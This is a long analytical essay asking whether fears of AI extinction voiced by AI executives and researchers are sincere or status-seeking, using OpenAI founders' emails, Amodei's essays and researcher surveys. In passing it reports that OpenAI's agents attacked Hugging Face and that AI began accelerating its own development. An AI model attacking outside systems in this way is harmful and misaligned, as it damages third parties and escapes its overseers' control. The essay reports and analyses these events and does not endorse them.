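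Sun also spoke to lab researchers off the record, for about an hour each. She said it wasn't unusual for them to think there was about a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everybody. When she asked why they were building it, some said the benefits would be worth the risk, and others said somebody else would build it if they didn't. Some also wanted a financial stake before machines took most of the jobs. She didn't report anyone saying the work made them feel important, but hardly anyone would say that to a journalist. Some did admit to wanting money, which suggests they weren't giving her only flattering answers.

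In *It might not be true but it is real*, the investor Hunter Walk (2025) recognised the scene in Sun's essay but asked whether it fitted most of the local technology community or only a narrow, influential group of very online people between 18 and 32. Some of the researchers Sun interviewed were her friends, and people who go to parties are easier to meet. An engineer who thinks about AI risk on the train and then goes home to his children would probably not appear in her work.

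### Who talks to an observer

Reporters face a similar problem at companies and universities. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported from inside Anthropic in 2023 and found many of its staff deeply anxious about what they were building. But companies choose whether to admit reporters, and one that wants to seem responsible may be glad to have them meet its most anxious employees. In the same year, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post wrote about student AI safety groups at elite universities and the wealthy donors who supported them. Such groups can offer friends, money and useful contacts as well as arguments about AI risk, so membership alone is weak evidence of why a student joined.

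One employee of a leading AI company has said that people generally become more worried as they learn more about the technology. If that is true, and learning causes the worry, it suggests that the concern is sincere. But people who are already worried may study the subject harder, and those who learn the most about AI at a lab also spend the most time with worried colleagues. Knowing a great deal about AI also doesn't always make people worried, as LeCun and Huang show. A fairer test would follow engineers who learn the same things, some among worried colleagues and others not.

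The same employee thought that lower-level staff talked about extinction more than executives did, and that executives usually talked about it less as commercial pressure grew. He suspected that if executives did exaggerate their concern, they would do it to placate their own worried staff. In that case the executives would be seeking approval, but many of their employees would have to be sincerely worried.

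Observers have mostly overlooked the people who stopped worrying about AI. Some of them presumably left Berkeley, took ordinary jobs and no longer go to the parties where writers look for sources. It would be useful to ask them whether they stopped worrying before they left or only after they had made new friends. Those who stopped while everyone around them was still worried had probably found something wrong with the arguments. If most stopped only after leaving, without having learned anything new about AI, they had probably worried in large part because the people around them did.

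## What AI leaders wrote early, in private and in public

People who stopped worrying about AI have left few records, but several people who later led AI companies left dated statements of their concern. We can use these to check whether their concern rose and fell with how respectable it was to worry about AI. A lawsuit has also made some of their private letters public, and these may show whether they feared AI, enjoyed the thought of deciding humanity's future, or both.

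### Before the concern was respectable

In 2011 Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer from the rationalist community that AI was his "no.1 risk for this century". He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part. Hardly anyone outside a few small circles took such talk seriously at the time, so it was an odd way to advertise a new company. At the end of that year he repeated an earlier forecast that human-level AI would most likely arrive around 2025. In these remarks he predicted a disaster but did not present himself as the man who would prevent it, so they do not support the heroic-role version.

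Amodei's record begins in October 2013, when he took part in a conversation about the strategy of Yudkowsky's research institute. Alexander uses this conversation to argue that Amodei was worried about AI risk before he had a company, though taking part in such a discussion doesn't prove that he was worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his interest later, writing that he joined the field in 2014 for the sake of medicine, soon realised that AI would also bring serious risks, and was working on those risks by 2016. Someone inventing a reputation for foresight would be unlikely to leave out the 2013 conversation, his earliest evidence, but Amodei may have been shortening the story.

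Amodei's position in 2017 is clearer. He was an ordinary employee of OpenAI when he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is right, Amodei's worry was not earning him much admiration from OpenAI's leaders.

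Legg, like Amodei in 2013, was talking to people who took AI risk seriously. These dates are too early for fame to have been the reward, but the respect of a few dozen smart friends could have been.

### As its reputation changed

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Musk and Stephen Hawking warned the public about AI. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By then famous people had endorsed the concern, so the timing test is less favourable to Altman than to Legg or Amodei. He may have found the arguments convincing when he came across them, as many readers of Bostrom did, but he would also have noticed that famous people believed them.

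Musk says his concern made a powerful friend think less of him. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI came about essentially because of a discussion with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk said Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. This is Musk's own account, given years later in a lawsuit where it helped his case. There is better evidence that other powerful people mocked him. In April 2016 a *New York Times* journalist asked his office to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called his fears "hysterical". Musk wrote back to his aide that any powerful technology is a double-edged sword, a phrase he used about AI on the witness stand ten years later.

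In 2023 the concern became mainstream. Musk signed the March open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. That same month, according to OpenAI, he started xAI, a competing AI company. Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, but he didn't think a pause was worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By not backing a pause, he passed up a good opportunity to win the approval of people worried about AI, though a pause would also have stopped his own company.

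We can learn little from people who became more worried in 2023, because AI had improved dramatically at about the same time. The years 2024 and 2025 are more useful, because AI kept improving while the concern lost favour. Sun found that investors and start-up founders despised doomers, and in February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames some of the backlash on sensational voices who became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

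Altman's public position did change in those years. In May 2025, two years after he had asked for licences, he told senators that requiring government approval in advance, as in Europe, would be disastrous. We would expect that change if he were seeking status, but also if he were protecting OpenAI's business, since by then there was much more of it for a regulator to interfere with. He could also have remained afraid of AI and changed his mind about regulators.

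Amodei published his warning in January 2026, before concern about AI risk recovered. His 38-page essay, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention. He gave Axios the text in advance, so he certainly wanted an audience. But the US government was an unfriendly audience, and a chief executive who cared only about its approval would have written about AI's benefits, such as curing cancer.

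Amodei was careful to distance himself from "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly or sounded too weird. Quartz called Amodei's essay a "positioning statement". Both have a point, because calling other worried people religious lowers their standing and makes Amodei look sensible and moderate. But someone who only wanted to persuade sceptical officials would have had reason to do the same.

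In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Financial Express lists Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, among those who backed him, while Trump called concerns about AI a hoax. Musk said only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this didn't commit him to any policy.

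Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, and both were new evidence. Since the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But he published the essay within days of Coxon's resignation, when the warning had suddenly become popular, so the date fits sincere belief and status-seeking about equally well. If he had published it in early August, after the attack became public but before Coxon became famous, the date would have been better evidence of his motives.

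### The letters behind OpenAI

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit. Musk later sued the company, accusing the others of betraying that purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects dozens of their emails, made public through the litigation and two OpenAI blog posts. The two sides chose most of what was released, each to make the other look bad. One reader commented under the collection that people discuss power by telephone to avoid a paper trail. If that is true, it is probably easier to find vanity than scheming in these emails.

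In the first email in the collection, sent on 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Many of the top 50 or so researchers would work on it for start-up-like pay, and a non-profit would hold the technology for the world.

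The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Altman reasoned the same way about Google and AI. The comparison also makes the project's organiser a very important person. It is the strongest sign of the heroic role in the early letters, but it is also a natural way to describe gathering the best scientists in a hurry, and Altman doesn't dwell on it. The other founders came closest to the same idea in July 2017, when Brockman listed an undated "government project" as the last stage of OpenAI's development.

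Altman was writing to a very rich man who already feared AI and whose help he wanted. Sounding worried was therefore likely to please him, and a grand historical comparison might too. Although the letter was private, it was also a sales pitch, so it is weaker evidence of what Altman believed than a letter to someone who dismissed that fear would have been.

A month later Altman proposed that five people should govern the laboratory: Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and decide together how to do so when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. The plan gave the five a heroic role, which neither Altman nor Musk seems to have found strange. In his email Altman also said that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and he discussed a public letter in favour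 of regulation, which Musk wouldn't have to sign.

A more revealing email from Musk, sent in November 2015, came out in the 2026 trial. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* reports that Musk promised Altman as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", Musk wrote, "then action should follow belief". He added that he would have to "bite the bullet" and admit that he was really involved, and that this would shock many people.

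This is good evidence that Musk was afraid. He was explaining to a partner who already agreed with him why he had to give up some of his time, and he presented public credit as a drawback, the opposite of what we would expect from the heroic-role version. But he also cared about public support. The same month, he told Brockman that the launch announcement should appeal to ordinary people because it was very valuable to have them root for OpenAI. He also wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion, since $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

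The two opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the announcement promise to benefit humanity and spread the technology widely, and neither mentions extinction. But in January 2016 the founders privately discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so fast that nobody can respond. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such an AI, although sharing its research would help with recruitment for now. If the founders had been using fear to impress people, we would expect more of it in the announcement than in the letters. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to hire researchers, many of whom thought talk of extinction was silly.

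### Control and credit

OpenAI's founders wrote about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, at least as anxiously as about machines. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A PC Gamer journalist who read the case documents thought that almost everyone involved in OpenAI was obsessed with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands, according to the version of the email published by Tech Emails.

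We can't infer much about motive from this kind of rivalry. Someone who sincerely believes that another person may use AI to rule the world has a strong reason to want control of it, but so does someone who wants to be important. Wanting other people to know that you are in control is better evidence about motive, because recognition by itself doesn't make AI safer.

Musk seems to have wanted both. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though this would change quickly, and that he would not be comfortable with less than 25 per cent of the influence on a future board. He thought the board might need sixteen members if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator over artificial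 general intelligence. They reminded Musk that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job.

That remark is the best evidence in the letters for the heroic-role version. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Brockman repeated it in court in 2026, but he was a defendant by then, so his testimony adds little. The original letter is stronger evidence because it was sent to Musk himself, long before the lawsuit, and he would have known if it was false. He replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, but he didn't deny having made the remark. There is a more innocent explanation for his remark, since employees and investors do need to know who makes the decisions, and a less flattering one for his colleagues' worry.

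Musk also cared a great deal about how OpenAI looked. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. After Microsoft dropped them, he wrote that it would be worth far more than $50 million for OpenAI not to look like Microsoft's marketing tool. But a laboratory that depended on being trusted also had practical reasons to care about its reputation.

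Sutskever and Brockman were also suspicious of Altman. They told him that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they wondered whether AI was truly his primary motivation. They also asked how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied to the group in one line that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. He told Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, that he had lost a lot of trust in the two men and found their messages childish at times. His closest colleagues evidently suspected a motive that he hadn't disclosed, but they didn't claim to know what it was, and many people with no opinion about extinction also want powerful positions.

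The two authors also criticized themselves, admitting that the prospect of financial return had driven their decisions and that they had avoided thinking seriously about what success would mean "because it seemed so hubristic". In the same letter they said that if the project succeeded, theirs would be "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". They saw themselves in a heroic role, and their embarrassment about it kept them from asking who would control the AI.

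Brockman is the only founder whose diary became evidence. A diary is a better test than a letter because the writer doesn't expect anyone to read it. According to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*, he wrote about aspiring to $1 billion and called the non-profit mission "a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk had cherry-picked the entries and that they read very differently in context. Even on the most damaging reading, the entries are about money, so they support the commercial explanation more than status-seeking.

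Brockman's email of January 2018 comes closer to status-seeking. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and listed ways to keep it. One was to put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Another was to have researchers see OpenAI as a place that did public good. He was writing to colleagues who agreed with him, so he had little reason to pretend. He seems to have believed in the danger and also seen that a company could win a lot of respect by taking it seriously. That respect would go to OpenAI and help it hire people and advise governments.

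The draft of OpenAI's charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 is hard to reconcile with a wish to be the hero. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That promise would be much easier to make for someone who only wanted humanity to survive than for someone who needed to be its saviour. However, OpenAI gave up little by making it in 2018, when nobody was close, and would have had a large say in whether a rival cared enough about safety.

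The trial revealed much more about control than about fear. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk "we're not going to talk about extinction in this case". Out of the jury's hearing, she also remarked that he was building a company in exactly the same field despite the risks he described. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour to testify, said that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but it had not been asked to decide whether the founders were really afraid.

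### Amodei's public essays

Amodei played little part in these letters, so most of the evidence about how he sees himself comes from his public essays. Some of their language is grand. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with an astronomer who may represent humanity before aliens, and it promises a "battle plan". *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree whom two hobbits try to rouse in *The Lord of the Rings*. In both cases he is describing the situation more than himself, and writers often open essays about large subjects with large images.

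His "race to the top" argument about Anthropic matters more. He says a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds pushes its rivals to copy its precautions. In the November essay he says this lets Anthropic make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He adds that the method works best for a company in the lead, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. So by his reasoning the world is safer if his company is ahead, which gives it a special and profitable role.

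The mechanism he describes also depends partly on admiration. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If he is right, the desire for a good reputation can make AI companies safer, however one judges the people who have it. He offers no figures, and a rival could adopt a practice because it works.

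He also asks for outside control of AI companies, including his own. In the September essay he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. He wants governments to require the same of other leading companies. Next he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. This is close to what Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives in 2017, when the idea had won Amodei little support there.

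Letting inspectors in is evidence against the heroic-role version, because inspectors can embarrass the leader who admits them. The evidence is not very strong, since the proposal doesn't stop Anthropic from training models, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. In November he went further and called for legislation, including mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The legislation would give people outside his company some of the most important decisions about AI, which counts against the idea that he mainly wants to make them himself, although he also drafted the outline of the law.

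## Surveys of who is worried

Amodei, Altman and Musk are a small and unusual group, and we can't learn from their letters how many other people share their fear. If the fear mainly marks people as Silicon Valley insiders, it should be rare among researchers who live elsewhere, don't run a company and have never read LessWrong. Surveys can test that, and because people answer them in private, they can't impress anyone with a frightening estimate.

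### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About one in ten (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. These details come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

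In its main question about existential risk, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought progress in AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. AI Impacts asked other respondents slightly different versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

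These answers cover more than the chance that everyone dies. A researcher who thinks machines might permanently take power from people but leave them alive could also give a high answer.

The table shows how the survey has changed. Its last column gives the year by which researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the years from Portfolio.

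| Survey | Respondents | Conferences and journals covered | Even chance of machines doing every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 |

In the 2016 survey, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. That year, Cegłowski could still present fear of superintelligence as the eccentricity of a few clever people. The survey is therefore some evidence that researchers were concerned before such concern was widely admired, although it drew on only 352 people.

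The median answer to the main question doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small group moves from 5 to 10. The average rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

By December 2024, investors and start-up founders had begun to look down on AI doomers. If researchers had been worrying for the sake of status, we might have expected their concern to fall instead of rising slightly. But AI had also improved in the meantime, which could have increased their concern, and professors in Munich or Seoul may not know or care what San Francisco investors think of them.

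### What private answers rule out

AI Impacts publishes totals and percentages, so a researcher gets no invitations or admiration for giving any particular answer. Its methods *FAQ* mentions $50 payments, which were meant to encourage more replies and didn't depend on what people answered.

Most of the concern in these surveys is therefore unlikely to be conscious pretence, though unconscious status-seeking remains possible. The answers also don't show whether the same researchers would give higher numbers in public. Testing that would take the experiment with named and anonymous groups proposed earlier.

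Conformity is harder to exclude. Researchers may repeat whatever their field considers a respectable answer, even in private. Ten per cent is a comfortable answer because it seems thoughtful without seeming extreme. By 2024 Hinton and Bengio had both been warning about extinction for more than a year, so an answer of zero may have begun to seem complacent.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers a partial check, because it asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, gave a median risk of 5 per cent for the end of human power, the same as everyone else. So the result doesn't depend on enthusiasts who have absorbed the views of a close community. But many researchers estimated this risk after hardly considering the subject.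 They were probably sincere, but we shouldn't treat their answers as the product of careful study.

### Who replied

When Grace presented the 2023 results, one reader of her *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers aren't worried and may not have opened the survey. If so, respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. In 2023, 15 per cent of those invited took part, and in 2024 a smaller share did.

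We can work out how much this could matter. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as other researchers. The 51 per cent in the 2024 results would then correspond to a true share of about 34 per cent:

(51 ÷ 2) ÷ (51 ÷ 2 + 49) ≈ 0.34

If worried people were three times as likely as others to reply, the true share who are worried would be about 26 per cent. For the true share to be 5 per cent, they would have to be about twenty times as likely. Such bias could therefore easily make a worried minority look like a majority, but it is unlikely to have produced nearly all the concern.

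AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that the bias was modest in 2023. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 per cent said that the social effects of very capable machines had particularly interested them, which limits how many could have been committed AI safety researchers. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and it admits that people in AI safety are probably more eager to take part and that some critics refuse on principle. The check on people who had thought little about the subject is the most convincing part of its defence, because such people are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire to spread alarm.

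### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a question can change the answers considerably. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one version of the question about extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent, while the median for each of two very similar versions was 5 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question.

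Researchers' answers about timing depend heavily on the question. In 2024 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why they differ by 56 years. If answers can shift by half a century when the question changes, the respondents probably don't have a precise estimate of the risk of extinction either.

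The exact figure matters less to the status explanation than whether researchers far from Silicon Valley are worried at all. Many were, whichever version of the question they were asked. A critic could fairly dispute a headline that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but could not easily argue from the same data that hardly any of them see a serious risk.

### Researchers far from Silicon Valley

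The AI Impacts sample is good for testing the insider-marker version because most of its participants aren't insiders. Alexander, defending the people accused, pointed out that most 2024 participants were academics without company ties. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds participants.

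In 2023 AI Impacts also found medians of at least 5 per cent among researchers in both industry and universities, and among people with first degrees from each of the United States, Europe and Asia. Those who had studied in Asia had a higher median than the others but were less likely to reply, so representing them fully would probably have raised the survey's overall level of worry slightly. Some of them may have moved to California since, but if people worried about AI mainly to gain status in Silicon Valley, this group should have been the least worried.

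The worried researchers also don't form an obvious camp. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought very capable AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make researchers most hopeful, and 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Since about half put the risk at 10 per cent or more, some of that half evidently didn't want AI to slow down. A researcher's risk estimate would therefore be a poor signal of group membership, because it wouldn't show other members which side the researcher was on.

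More researchers may now want a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The question differed from the one AI Impacts asked, so the two figures don't measure a trend. Even if opinion did shift, researchers could have been responding to new evidence from the attack on Hugging Face, to the famous people who called for a slowdown, or to both.

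Estimates are much higher among people who choose to attend an event on the subject. At the Harvard event mentioned earlier, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was about 50 per cent, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. The audience answered two years later than the 2023 researchers and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, which may explain part of the gap. But they answered anonymously, so we can't attribute the gap to showing off. People who already thought doom likely were presumably more interested in attending, and some may have picked up their estimates from friends.

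The idea that concern about AI risk marks someone as an insider is therefore a poor explanation of why AI researchers in general worry. It could still help explain why some people in close-knit circles give estimates like 50 or 80 percent, or mention them so often, because an extreme form of a common belief can still show that someone belongs to a group.

### What researchers mention without prompting

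AI Impacts asked people directly to put a number on the risk of extinction. In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London ran a larger survey, with 4,260 respondents according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). That survey asked an open question about people's main worry about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk, as Portfolio reports.

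Almost no respondents mentioned extinction when given a blank text box. This counts against the view that talk of extinction brings prestige among AI researchers, because people seeking credit for the worry would be expected to mention it. But the questionnaire was anonymous, so respondents had little credit to gain from their answers.

This result is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the AI Impacts numbers. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of losing everything would surely mention it before a problem like false information. Portfolio suggests that people can believe a disaster is possible while thinking more about other problems day to day, as most of us do with nuclear war. AI Impacts' own results fit that explanation. In 2024, 83 per cent of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern,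 compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The London survey has weaknesses too. AI Impacts, which is not neutral because it runs a rival survey, says that only 4 per cent of those invited replied and about a fifth of the completed responses were left out. The two surveys reached different people, so we can't be sure how many researchers would give a 10 per cent risk but not mention it.

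### The public

Ordinary Americans also worry about extinction. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63 per cent thought humans would probably lose control of AI, while 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites surveys by two organisations that campaign on AI risk. In a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI, and in one by the AI Policy Institute, 83 per cent wanted to regulate AI or slow it down.

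On the broader question of whether AI will do good, the public is much more pessimistic than AI experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, but only 17 per cent of American adults did. Pessimism about AI can't do much to distinguish the elite from the public when the public is more pessimistic.

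But the polls are weak evidence that people came to the fear independently. Most of the public hasn't studied the arguments and may be repeating films, news reports or the executives whose motives are in question. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer for someone who won't think about the question again. All of these polls are American, so they can't show whether people worry as much in countries where Silicon Valley's leaders get less attention.

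### Forecasters

Forecasters gain respect by being right, which should make them wary of fashionable exaggeration. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical specialist put the risk that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at about 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at around 0.4 per cent.

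Both figures are far below the 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, but the tournament asked only about extinction this century and took place before ChatGPT appeared. The gap between specialists and superforecasters is harder to explain this way, since both groups answered the same question. People who choose to study AI risk were probably worried to begin with, and they work among worried colleagues. They may also know more about AI. Nobody can yet score either group's forecasts of extinction, so the superforecasters' record on elections and wars is only a limited guide to which group is right.

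More recent estimates often concern disasters smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers questioned 272 experts over three rounds about 24 kinds of risk. IDM reports that the experts gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a very bad cyberattack might be enough to cause such losses. Someone could therefore expect a catastrophe of this kind and still think extinction absurd.

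The experts in this study answered anonymously, so they didn't have to please anyone famous. They then saw their colleagues' reasoning and could revise their answers. Any who did might have been conforming to the group, or they might have changed their minds because the reasons were good.

### Company staff and their bosses

We know much less about what AI company staff say in confidence. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of the 22 recorded interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high.

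Unlike respondents to a confidential survey, the speakers in these interviews gave their names and appeared on camera, so they could gain or lose standing by what they said. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Sun's off-the-record conversations are better evidence that staff say the same in private.

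Chief executives are even harder to judge from surveys, because a survey describes what is typical of a large group and almost everything about Altman's position is untypical. If he were the one person in a thousand who warns of extinction because he enjoys being important, the AI Impacts results would look the same. Company leaders also seem to differ from other experts. Portfolio cites a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose median expert expects far less progress in AI than the heads of the leading companies do. The leaders may be overrating their own work, as the heroic-role version suggests, or promoting it to investors, or they may have seen models that the experts haven't.

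The surveys weaken Huang's argument that the executives must have ulterior reasons. If hundreds of researchers with nothing to sell give similar warnings in private, an executive could easily believe them too. Altman's letters are still more useful than the survey answers of 1,580 other people for judging whether he believes the warnings.

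## What people gain and give up by warning

A researcher gives up almost nothing by answering a survey, but she can lose most of her wealth by quitting an AI company. Actions are therefore better evidence of motive than words, as long as we count what people gain by them as well as what they lose. In each case we can ask whether someone who wanted only admiration would have done the same, given what they could expect at the time.

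### What a warning can earn

AI safety is now a paid career. Donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into the field, and charities fund fellowships in which newcomers try the research for a few months. AI companies pay the most. Fortune (2026) reports that stock pay at OpenAI averages about $1.5 million per employee. A safety researcher there receives the same kind of stock as a colleague who dismisses the risk of extinction, so she could earn it without ever mentioning that risk.

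Altman owned no equity in OpenAI when Fortune described his finances in February 2026, and his salary in 2024 was $76,001, though other investments had given him a fortune of about $3.1 billion. He had little to gain directly from a higher OpenAI share price, so greed is a weaker explanation of his warnings than it would be for most chief executives, and a wish to be important is a more plausible one. He does have access to powerful people. In July 2026 he told reporters at the US Capitol that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But officials would want to talk to the head of OpenAI whatever he said about extinction.

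A warning can benefit less powerful people more. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Very few people get rewards this large, and many who read Coxon's posts thought he was deluded or advertising.

### Three resignations

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He had already won the Turing Award and was near the end of his career, so he gave up less by resigning than most people would. He also expressed some regret about the work that had made him famous, which a man guarding his reputation might have avoided. But the warning made him much better known outside computer science. His resignation is decent evidence against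 the commercial explanation, because he left the company he might have been promoting, but it is weak evidence about whether he wanted admiration.

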